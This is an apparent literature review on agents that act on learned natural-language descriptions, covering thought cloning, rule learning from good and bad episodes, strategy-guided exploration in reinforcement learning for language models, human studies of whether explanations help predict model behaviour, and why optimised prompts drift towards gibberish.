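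Words also mattered more as the number of instructions grew. When the instructor used arbitrary codes, its win rate fell from 49.7% with 250 instructions to 43.1% with 500. The win rate of an instructor that read the words in order rose from 55.4% to 57.9%. This is the advantage one would hope for in the treasure hunt, and here a direct comparison supports it.

The executor didn't always behave sensibly, even when its instruction was sensible. Hu and colleagues also saw the instructor order attacks with units it didn't have, after which the executor played weakly. The executor sometimes acted without any instruction, partly because the people it imitated had done so. Hu and colleagues trained both networks only by imitation. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), a later study of the same game, examines how training for reward can change the way networks use words.

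### An agent that changed its mind too often

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) trains an agent in which an instructor network writes a short thought at every step, such as "open red door to explore", and a second network takes that thought as input and chooses the action. The agent acts in BabyAI, a grid of nine rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes, where missions include fetching one object and putting it next to another. The training data came from a hand-coded program that solves the missions. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's internal plans into English and collected a million examples.

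They compared the agent with one that imitated only the actions, and with a version that had nearly the same architecture but passed unlabelled numbers from the first network to the second. The agent that thought in words learned faster and ended up better than both, and its lead over plain imitation grew as the missions became longer and more complicated than those in training. But as in the treasure hunt, the words carried extra information. The agent could copy the solver's plans, while the version with unlabelled numbers had to learn what a useful plan was without examples. The result shows that learning from someone's plans is valuable, but not whether it helps to have those plans in words.

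An early version of the agent did well in training but often failed in tests. Hu and Clune could see from its thoughts that it was switching back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. Its behaviour as a whole was aimless, even though each thought was a reasonable goal. They realised that the agent had trained only with the solver's perfect thoughts, so it had never learned to recover from a bad one. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. Sampling a purposeful sentence therefore produces purposeful behaviour only if the agent sticks with it for long enough. The case also shows how readable text can help people debug a model.

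The finished agent nearly always announced an action, such as picking something up, before taking it. Hu and Clune excluded ordinary movement from this measure. When they stopped the agent as soon as it had a thought about a forbidden action, they prevented almost all such actions. This is impressive, but the thoughts and actions in the training data already matched almost perfectly, because the solver's plans had determined nearly all the actions. People who talk while they play a game are less consistent. Hu and Clune suggested learning from videos of such people but did not try it.

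### Rules drawn from good and bad episodes

The agents so far needed people or a solver to supply descriptions for training. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, let the agent get its descriptions from its own experience, with help from a language model. Their method, PLLB, repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
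2. A language model reads the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule that separates them.
3. The agent updates its policy, with the rule as a guide.

For simple games, the third step modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. After the agent takes the action, gets reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

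Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′. In PLLB, it is the action b with the highest value of

Q(s′, b) + λ log π(b | s′)

where π(b | s′) is the probability that a language model picks b after reading the rule and a description of s′. The number λ sets how much the rule counts.

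Suppose the table estimates 0.5 for action A and 0.6 for action B, but the language model, following the rule, gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. With λ = 0.25, A scores 0.5 + 0.25 × log 0.9 = 0.47 and B scores 0.6 + 0.25 × log 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent chooses A. If experience later puts B's estimate more than about 0.55 above A's, the agent chooses B despite the rule. The rule matters most before the agent knows much, and a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it.

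Strictly speaking, the language isn't much of a bottleneck, because the table also learns directly from rewards. This direct learning is necessary, since an agent that used only the rules never solved a maze within the time limit.

#### The number-matching game

In the simplest test, a speaker sees five balls, two of them blue, and must help a listener find the blue ones by sending only numbers. All 120 one-to-one matchings of numbers to balls work perfectly if both sides learn them, but people prefer the obvious one, in which "3" means ball 3.

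Ordinary Q-learning agents solved the game but settled on arbitrary conventions. With PLLB, the listener's behaviour came to match the human convention almost exactly. One early rule was to choose ball 4 whenever the speaker sent 2, 3, 4 or 5. In the same example, the fifth rule was to choose the number the speaker sent. Srivastava and colleagues score the match with the human convention from 0 to 1 and call this score "interpretability".

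To check that the content of the rules mattered, they also ran the method with rules they had corrupted, for example by telling the language model that the good episodes were the bad ones. A third version gave the language model only good episodes.

| Source of the rules | Reward after 500 episodes | Reward after 6,000 episodes | Match with human convention after 6,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
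| Good and bad episodes | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Good episodes only | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The corrupted rules slowed learning a lot, so the content of the rules mattered. But agents with corrupted rules still behaved more like people than agents without language did. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that language may push agents towards human-like behaviour even when it is wrong.

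Part of the human-like behaviour may come from the language model's tendency to repeat the number in its prompt, and not from the rule. To turn a rule into an action, the researchers gave the language model the rule, followed by the number that the speaker had sent and the unfinished sentence "So I should select". If the number was 3, the model was likely to complete the sentence with 3, almost whatever the rule was. In that case, someone who read one of the corrupted rules would be misled about what the listener would do, even though the listener's policy scored higher on "interpretability" than one learned without language.

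The language model's habits can't fully explain PLLB's behaviour, though. In another test, the speaker used a fixed, scrambled code, and PLLB's listener learned it faster than a listener with a human-written instruction to match the speaker's number. In one case, the final rule correctly listed the code ball by ball. So the method can find and describe a strange convention when using it earns reward.

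#### Mazes, birds and a paper bag

Srivastava and colleagues next used mazes of 7 by 7 squares with a hidden pattern. A red square meant the best move was south, and a blue square meant north and then east. All the final rules included the meaning of red, and 60% included the meaning of blue.

The rules didn't help on the first maze, where an ordinary Q-learning agent learned just as fast. In a new maze with the same colour code, the agent with rules learned faster than the others. Its advantage over the ordinary Q-learning agent isn't surprising, because the Q-learning agent couldn't perceive colour. A fairer comparison is with an agent that received the colour as an extra number. That agent carried some of its knowledge over to the new maze, but it learned more slowly overall and couldn't recover when the colours changed meaning. The agent with rules adapted, and all its final rules stated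 the new meaning of red.

In one task, a model described a photograph of a bird and another model drew a picture from the description. The reward depended on whether the drawing got a certain feature right, such as the bird's colour, but the describing model wasn't told which feature counted. After three rounds of rules based on good and bad examples, the score for colour rose from 1.69 to 2.93. Rules from good examples alone raised it to 2.64, and corrupted rules lowered it to 1.43. With only good examples, the language model often picked out irrelevant features, such as what the bird was doing. Bad examples help because the rule then has to account for the failures too.

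In the last task, a robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag. A model given only a picture of the bag produces the advice to grip the handles, as most people would, but the bag can tear. After comparing good and bad grasps, the model produced the advice to grip the middle of the bag, and the robot learned faster with this advice than with the handle advice or with no rules. A sampled sentence therefore gives an agent a goal, but only the reward can show whether the goal is good.

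PLLB's rules also helped people in several studies, but Srivastava and colleagues didn't compare them with a learned numerical code. They argue that such a code would need training on many versions of a task before it meant anything, whereas a language model already has useful abstractions. That's a reasonable argument for using language, but it also means that the structure comes from earlier training on human writing, as it did in the treasure hunt.

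### Sampling strategies with large language models

Large language models can now both propose a plan and carry it out. The agent most similar to the one in the treasure hunt comes from *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025). One copy of the language model samples a hypothesis about how the world works. A second copy acts for a whole episode as if the hypothesis were true, and a third then updates the agent's written beliefs. This is a version of posterior sampling, an older method that picks hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The 2017 agent gave each of its 100 descriptions ten episodes, however badly the first few went. An agent that updates its beliefs could drop the description "below the circle" after a hole or two. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026),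 the language-based version keeps the original method's efficient exploration and also succeeds in Wordle, the word-guessing game.

Most of the recent work is about training language models by reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and then makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. And as *Poly-EPO* (2026) notes, this kind of training quickly narrows a model's varied behaviour down to a few approaches that earn high rewards. (Its own remedy is to score a set of attempts by their average reward multiplied by the diversity of their strategies.)

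Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, often doesn't make an agent try meaningfully different actions. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) show this in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* with a phone agent that has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a small menu. When they sampled 16 actions in the ordinary way, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name and never opened the menu. When they had it write a strategy first, and used a high temperature only for the strategy, it tapped several parts of the dialogue box. Most of these taps were still wrong, but one opened the menu.

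Szot and colleagues built this into training. They also had the model look at strategies that had failed earlier and come up with something different. They then tested the trained models on new tasks in four settings:

| Success on new tasks, % | Before training | GRPO | With sampled strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Operating a phone | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Tidying a simulated home | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
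| Using apps through tool calls | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO models also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gain in the last column comes from varying the strategies and learning from failed ones, not just from writing them. On the coding problems used for training, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best rival method reached a success rate of 64% and the new method reached 73%, so the new method must have taught the model to solve problems that the original practically never solved. A much smaller model (600 million parameters) hardly benefited. Presumably it couldn't produce good strategies or couldn't carry them out, and sampling doesn't help with either.

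For mathematics, a strategy can be as short as "Generating functions". If a model finds a certain kind of solution once in 100 attempts, a hint that raises the chance to one in ten cuts the average number of attempts needed from about 100 to about ten. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) used a small language model to suggest two such phrases for each problem, without solving it, and added one of them to about half of the attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained this way averaged 48.9% on five sets of problems. A model trained with GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight attempts and needed 32 to reach 48.7%.

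Lee and colleagues also found that phrases picked at random worked better than those ranked most helpful. This fits the original argument about exploration quite well. The descriptions don't have to be right, as long as each leads to a coherent attempt and the attempts differ.

It still matters that the model responds to the content of the phrase. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, tested this more directly than anyone did in 2017. They grouped a model's solutions by the patterns of numbers inside the network, identified seven candidate strategies, and wrote a short instruction for each. Then they checked whether each instruction moved new solutions towards the right group, and five of the seven did. The instructions had 88% of the effect of complete worked examples. Placebo instructions, with the same length and form but no strategy, had almost no effect,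 so the mere presence of an instruction did very little here, unlike in the number-matching game.

After Cui and colleagues trained a model with these strategies, it also solved 26% of the problems that the original model had failed 16 times in a row, compared with 17% for GRPO and 19% for training with a fixed set of randomly chosen strategies. During ordinary training, some of the instructions gradually stopped working before the model had learned to use the strategy on its own, so Cui and colleagues added a term to the training objective to keep the instructions effective.

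Both of these mathematics systems use the strategies only during training. Lee et al. and Cui et al. train the model to produce the successful solutions without the strategy as a hint, and the finished model gets only the problem. The strategies made exploration more purposeful, but what the model learned from it is in the weights, where nobody can read it. The 2017 agent, by contrast, kept its best description.

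## Can people read and use the descriptions?

Anyone who knows English can understand the sentence "go south on red squares". To find out whether it is useful, researchers have to compare people who have the description with people who have another aid or none. It would be evidence that the description is useful if people who had it predicted the model's behaviour more accurately, performed a task better themselves, or found an error that the others missed. Ratings of clarity or trust are weaker evidence, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

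Prediction tests can be too easy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes having people use an explanation to pick the agent's next action or its goal from a list. If the explanation names the action, people can copy it. The description "reach cell below the circle" would also give away the goal. A fairer test would use a new map, perhaps with two circles or with water below the only circle, and check whether people can predict where the agent will go.

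### Three studies of learned rules

Srivastava and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, from one study with students and two with paid crowdworkers. Their agents get rules from a language model that compares good and bad episodes.

In the student study, 50 people had to solve a 7-by-7 maze in as few steps as possible. They could see only the squares they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. As in the agents' mazes, red and blue squares signalled the best move. One group got no help. Another got a picture of a different maze with the same colour code and an arrow in every square showing the best move. The third group got a rule picked at random from those the agents had learned.

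The students with a rule took fewer steps than either other group. They also rated their aid more useful than the students with the picture rated theirs. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 17 people, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how much the rules helped.

The picture was also a weak comparison, because most of its arrows applied only to the old maze. Srivastava and colleagues report that students had trouble finding the part that carried over. A small key showing a downward arrow on a red square would have left out the irrelevant arrows without using words. The study therefore shows that a summary helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from language. The picture was not a task vector, either. A raw list of learned numbers would surely have been harder to use than arrows, while a good tool for interpreting the numbers might have been easier.

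The learned rules were sometimes messy. In one run, the first rule gave directions such as going north until the next wall and didn't mention colours. The eighth rule, at 66 words, had the right moves for red and blue but also included going east on white squares, which had no set meaning. A student could hit a few walls, then ignore the part about white squares and still do well.

A rule that helps people solve the maze may not help them predict the agent. A student needs only the parts of the rule that are true of the maze to solve it, but would have to know which parts the agent follows to predict its moves. The agent also used a table of learned values that the rule didn't mention. Srivastava and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict an agent's moves.

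In the second study, 20 crowdworkers used a drawing canvas and written instructions to rebuild pictures made of coloured shapes. Each person rebuilt five pictures from a language model's original instructions and five from instructions that the model wrote while following a learned rule. The original instructions could be very confusing. One described "at least five dots", mixed coordinate formats and grouped some of the dots by location. The learned rules included giving exact coordinates and naming each shape.

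Crowdworkers worked faster and more accurately with the instructions based on rules, and 55% preferred them. Another 10% found both kinds equally easy, and the rest preferred the original instructions because those gave them more freedom. But the crowdworkers saw only text that a model had written with a rule in its prompt, not the rules themselves. The result therefore shows that the rules improved the model's writing, but it is weak evidence that people can use the rules directly.

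The third study did give people rules. Twelve crowdworkers replaced the model that described bird photographs for an image generator. The score again depended on the bird's colour, its species or the background. Six people got a learned rule for one of these features, such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately", and the other six got none. One person without a rule wrote that barbed wire is an uncomfortable stop for a bird, while someone with a rule about colour described the same photograph as a red and black bird with a bright red chest and black wings.

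The rules produced a statistically significant increase in the scores for colour and species, but not for background. If the six people with rules were spread evenly over the three features, each rule had only two readers. The comparison also favoured the rules, because people without one didn't know what would count, so any hint to mention the colour would have helped. Still, the agent had learned from rewards alone which feature mattered, and stated it in a sentence that people could use immediately.

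Srivastava and colleagues warn that such rules could create false trust where safety matters, and they suggest having people verify the rules first. That would require people to notice when a rule is wrong, and none of the three studies measured whether they can.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction directly, using a simulated search-and-rescue team. One agent, an engineer, either clears rubble as soon as it finds it or explores every room first. Some moves fit both strategies, so someone watching them can't tell which one the engineer is following.

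The researchers trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the agent. For each move, a language model turned the questions that had led the tree to that move into an explanation. For example, if the tree had checked only for unexplored rooms, the explanation could be that the engineer was exploring and ignoring the rubble.

In the study, 29 participants guessed the agent's next move, read an explanation and guessed again. With the tree-based explanations, the odds of a correct guess were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model had written from samples of the agent's behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the tree's questions in plain template text. These ratios suggest that people guessed worse with either of the last two than with no explanation. Explanations by a human expert were about as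 good as the tree-based ones.

People couldn't use the template text, even though it is in English and is the most literal account of what the tree did. They liked the explanations written from samples of behaviour about as much as the tree-based ones, even though they predicted far less accurately with the former. In interviews, some participants justified liking them by noting that they could be right for an agent with another strategy. Participants also couldn't tell which explanations contained invented details.

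A separate model produced these explanations after the fact, whereas a language-parameterized agent acts on its description. Many explanations that language models give for their own answers also come after the fact. Researchers have tested those for counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to changed questions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for explanations in free text. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. For each explanation, Chen and colleagues collected changed questions to which it implies an answer, and they defined

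precision = (number of those questions on which the model answers as implied) / (number of those questions)

A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions are more varied. An explanation can be precise but narrow, or broad but wrong.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision averaged about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02, where 1 is perfect, so picking the explanations that sound best wouldn't help a reader predict the model's answers.

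Chen and colleagues had no group without explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations added. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included that comparison. Their 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

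The gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, which is a problem because someone who feels sure of a prediction is less likely to check it.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they gave a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. A learned description may help more than these explanations because it usually is a criterion, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". But people can use a criterion to predict a model's answers only if the model applies it as they would.

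### Fluent text and wrong stories

Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer. It seems natural to read this text as a story in which each step leads to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can correctly tell which steps led to which.

Researchers took reasoning by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence's meaning was different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. The models ran without randomness, so only the deletion could cause a change.

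Eighty native English speakers, each with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. Each question marked a target sentence in the reasoning and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose removal would change the target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

On average, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Participants spent 52 seconds on a typical question and could earn a bonus for doing well, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Scientific or engineering background, experience with AI, and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

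Readers often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is lower than guessing would give.

The sentence that looks like the obvious source can be the wrong answer. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. One of the four earlier sentences repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the problem itself. The right answer was the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changed how the model began the next step.

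Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text instead of taking it at face value. This is sensible advice, but their test is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it measures what changes the next sentence rather than the final answer. Without the filler sentence, the model might still have worked out that James runs 540 metres a week. A reader could misjudge which sentence led to which and still understand why the answer is correct.

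The problem should be smaller for a short description. If a classifier was built to use a single sentence, the reader doesn't have to work out which text it was using. But if a model has a page of instructions, a person trying to find out why it made a bad decision would have to guess which instructions influenced it, and Levy and colleagues' participants were poor at a similar task.

### Comparing words with pictures and scores

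Even the better results for text don't show that it is better than a readout from vectors. Someone inspecting vectors would realistically use a tool that turns the numbers into something people can understand, rather than read the raw numbers.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of this kind. Their agent represents each situation as a list of numbers and learns to predict how its actions will change the situation. The researchers trained a second network to predict backwards. Given the result a user wanted and the action that leads to it, this network predicts the numbers for the situation the agent should have been in beforehand, then converts them to a picture.

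The agent had to make coffee in a simple video game, and the researchers moved, blocked or removed objects so that it would fail. In an online study, 70 people tried to identify the cause by choosing from 16 combinations of an object and a phrase for what had happened to it. Everyone got a video and four snapshots. The 37 people who also got the generated pictures found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 who didn't. The group with the pictures took about the same time as the other group and reported less mental effort.

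So people can find errors with help from a vector that no one has put into words, but this task suited the tool unusually well. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to a single layout, so the generated pictures showed roughly what the scene had looked like before the tampering, and people could compare the two versions to spot the difference. No group in the study received a written explanation.

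The most similar experiment with text, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used a language model as the reader. For each of three smaller models, GPT-5 mini saw the model's answer to one question about a short passage and had to predict its answer to another question about the same passage. Some of the explanations it read came from attribution, which changes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. A template put the most influential sentence or word into a simple statement. Other explanations came from the smaller models themselves.

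| What GPT-5 mini was given | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The numbers are percentage-point gains in exactly correct predictions over giving no explanation. The models' reasoning helped most, but quoting only the most influential sentence helped much more than a fluent explanation written after the answer. Rewriting the attribution in smoother English removed most of its value. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' study, by contrast, a fluent version of the tree's questions had helped people. Perhaps rewriting can make a list of conditions easier to follow but can also blur a quotation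 that was already clear.

When GPT-5 mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, it still gained 18.2 points on average. Three quarters of the gain from reading the reasoning therefore came from information about the passages, which would help in predicting any competent model. This means an explanation can raise prediction scores without showing much about how the model that wrote it works.

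A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that compared how well people understood a model when one group used a learned description and another used a tool for interpreting vectors. It also found no study in which people judged optimised prompts, or the text inside a language bottleneck, by trying to use them. It is plausible that descriptions are easier for people to use than vectors, but the evidence is indirect.

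### One rule or three thousand

Most of these studies gave people one short text at a time, which is about as much as a treasure-hunting agent produces when it keeps one sentence per task. Agents that write a thought at every step or add every lesson to a playbook produce far more. The 18,282-token playbook mentioned earlier would take about an hour to read.

If a person needs 30 seconds to read a learned rule and judge whether it makes sense, 10 rules take five minutes and 3,000 take 25 hours. Rules can also conflict, and the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 rules and nearly 4.5 million for 3,000, too many for anyone to check.

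Reading a random sample would reveal common errors. If 1% of the rules are bad, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. But the sample would probably miss a single rule that causes serious harm. Large volumes of task vectors are also hard to inspect, so length reduces the advantage of words but doesn't necessarily make them harder to inspect than vectors.

Still, longer text isn't always worse. In Hong and Roth's comparison, GPT-5 mini gained 13.8 points on average from the most influential sentence and 16.9 points from the top three. Adding that single sentence's most influential words was meant to make the explanation more specific, but it reduced the gain to 8.6 points. I found no experiment that varied the length of a learned description and measured how well people understood it.

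Language models could do the reading when there is too much for people. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two details. Other language models predicted the answer for the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

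gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%, although the tasks were different. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, so they probably contained some information specific to the model that wrote them.

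Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every model that used them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less benefit. Five other language models predicted the behaviour of two Qwen models, and the original explanations did not improve their predictions. After training, the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong. They helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones.

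It is also unclear whether language models can stand in for human readers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on what an explanation implied about as well as people agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points, but they raised the accuracy of the stronger of two model judges by about 15 points and that of the weaker by about 30. A language model can therefore benefit from an explanation that barely helps a human reader.

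## Does the model act on what the words mean to a reader?

A person can understand a learned description perfectly and still misjudge the system that uses it. The description has an effect only through the interpreter, a neural network whose weights are as unreadable as any other network's. Andreas and colleagues call the interpreter a "black box" when they explain why their search can't use its structure.

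The search adds to the problem because it keeps whichever string gives the lowest loss. It can keep a string that means nothing, or the wrong thing, if that string happens to make the network perform well.

### Wrong descriptions and right answers

In the 2017 picture experiment, the classifier was usually right even though the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Andreas and colleagues explain that several descriptions can fit the same four pictures, and that part of a description can be enough to classify a new one. If the concept involves a circle and the new picture doesn't contain one, the classifier can reject the picture even if the rest of the description is wrong.

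The six picture examples in the paper's appendix suggest a third possible reason, that some mismatches are only differences in wording. For the concept "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", the system inferred "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse". In another, it left out only the colour of a pentagon. The classifier labelled the new picture correctly both times. In the other four, the inferred description was of a different arrangement of shapes, and the classifier was right twice, no better than chance. Six examples are far too few to establish a rate, but they fit the idea that accuracy depends on getting the meaning roughly right.

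The scores with true descriptions support this too. On concepts that hadn't appeared in training, the classifier scored 80% when the researchers gave it the true description and 72% when it had to find one itself. If the interpreter had treated descriptions as arbitrary codes, a new English sentence wouldn't have helped it. So it had learned a good deal of ordinary English, at least for coloured shapes.

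The text-editing results are harder to interpret. Inferred descriptions beat human-written ones (80% against 75%), either because the model generalised better than the annotators or because the search found strings that suited this particular network.

It's possible to check on a small scale whether the network follows the words, because anyone can carry out a text-editing rule by hand. The appendix has nine examples. In five of them, something doesn't match:

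| Inferred description | Input | Result of following it literally | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drop last two and add n l" | initials | initianl | initialnl | initialnl |
| "change last to m u if consonant" | prompters | promptermu | promptemu | promptemu |
| Add e after any letter that follows a g (paraphrased) | rag | rag | rage | rage |
| "change all o to u n" | regulation | regulatiunn | regulatinun | regulatiunn |
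| "the last two letters are replaced by y r" | exertion | exertiyr | exertiyr | exertion |

In the first four rows, the network didn't do what the description literally means. In three of those, it got the right answer because it departed from the literal meaning. A reader who checked the description "drop last two and add n l" against the examples would conclude that the system had learned the wrong rule, but it applied the right one.

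This may be because the network learned English from annotators who were writing quickly. If they often wrote "drop last two" when they should have written "drop the last one", the network may have learned what they tended to mean. Or it may use the description as a rough cue for choosing one of the transformations it saw in training. Either way, someone who took the words literally would mispredict the output.

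In the last row, the network behaved as one would hope. It followed a wrong description exactly and therefore produced a wrong output. A person could find the mistake by reading the description, so the text works here as the "interpretable debugging signal" promised in the paper.

### Random words and gibberish

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests the role of meaning more directly, by replacing sensible text with nonsense. It uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". A popular way to improve its accuracy was to have the language model GPT-3 list features of each class, then average CLIP's scores over phrases like "waffle, which has a round shape". The features look like reasons for the classification, so the method also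 seems interpretable.

Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3's features with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). Across eight image datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34% on its own, 58.56% with GPT-3's features, and 58.57% with random text. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's features beat random text by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

They attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each extra phrase shifts CLIP's representation of "waffle" a little, and the average of many shifted versions is more reliable than a single one. The phrases don't have to be true for this to work. Some of GPT-3's features were plainly unsuitable, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which the dataset included as a dish.

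The experiment doesn't show that CLIP ignores meaning, because every phrase kept the class name. Naming the general category of the pictures also helped. On satellite images, for example, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. The meaning of the class name and the category mattered, but the detailed features, which a reader would find most informative, added little more than random text did.

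If random text can work as well as sensible text, a search that selects prompts only for performance may end up with nonsense. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network by reinforcement learning to write prompts for language models. One of its prompts, for rewriting reviews in a different tone, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". On seven text classification tasks, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8%, against 68.6% for prompts written by people.

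When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to fluent text, it produced more readable prompts, such as "I love my life (", which worked much worse for these models. On the rewriting task, the score for preserving the content of the review fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

The nonsense prompts also kept much of their effect on other language models, including models of a different type. Transfer therefore shows that two models respond to a string in similar ways, but people may still respond to it differently. This makes the earlier GEPA result less conclusive. The prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen also improved GPT-4.1 Mini, which suggests that their meaning isn't specific to one network, but prompts with no clear meaning to a reader can transfer as well.

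Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why searches produce gibberish. Suppose the goal is to find a prompt q that makes a model give the answer a. The usual search minimises

−log P(a | q)

where P(a | q) is the probability of the answer given the prompt. Nothing in this formula favours natural text, and there are far more unnatural strings than natural ones, so the best string is likely to be unnatural. The remedy is to minimise

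−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

where P(q) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself. Say a nonsense string gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and a sensible question gives it 0.6. By the first formula (with natural logarithms), the nonsense wins with 0.11 against 0.51. If the language model gives the nonsense a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the question 10⁻¹⁵, the totals become 92.2 and 35.0, so the question wins easily. (These numbers are made up.)

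Nando Tezoh and colleagues tried this on 371 questions with a small Llama model. Their method changes a prompt one or two words at a time and uses the second formula to decide whether to accept each change. The resulting prompts were nearly as natural as real questions and only slightly less effective at producing the answer. A standard search without the extra term found prompts more effective than the real questions but almost unreadable.

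This also explains why the 2017 system produced readable English even though it searched for whatever worked. It tried only strings from its proposal model, which had learned to imitate human descriptions, so it never considered most nonsense strings. Modern systems that have a language model rewrite a prompt avoid most nonsense strings for the same reason.

A preference for natural text makes descriptions readable but doesn't make them faithful. Nando Tezoh and colleagues mention earlier work in which a fluency term produced natural-sounding prompts that barely resembled the original question. A fluent sentence that works for the wrong reasons is more dangerous than "Parameters Comparison )=(" because it doesn't look suspicious, so a reader is less likely to dismiss it.

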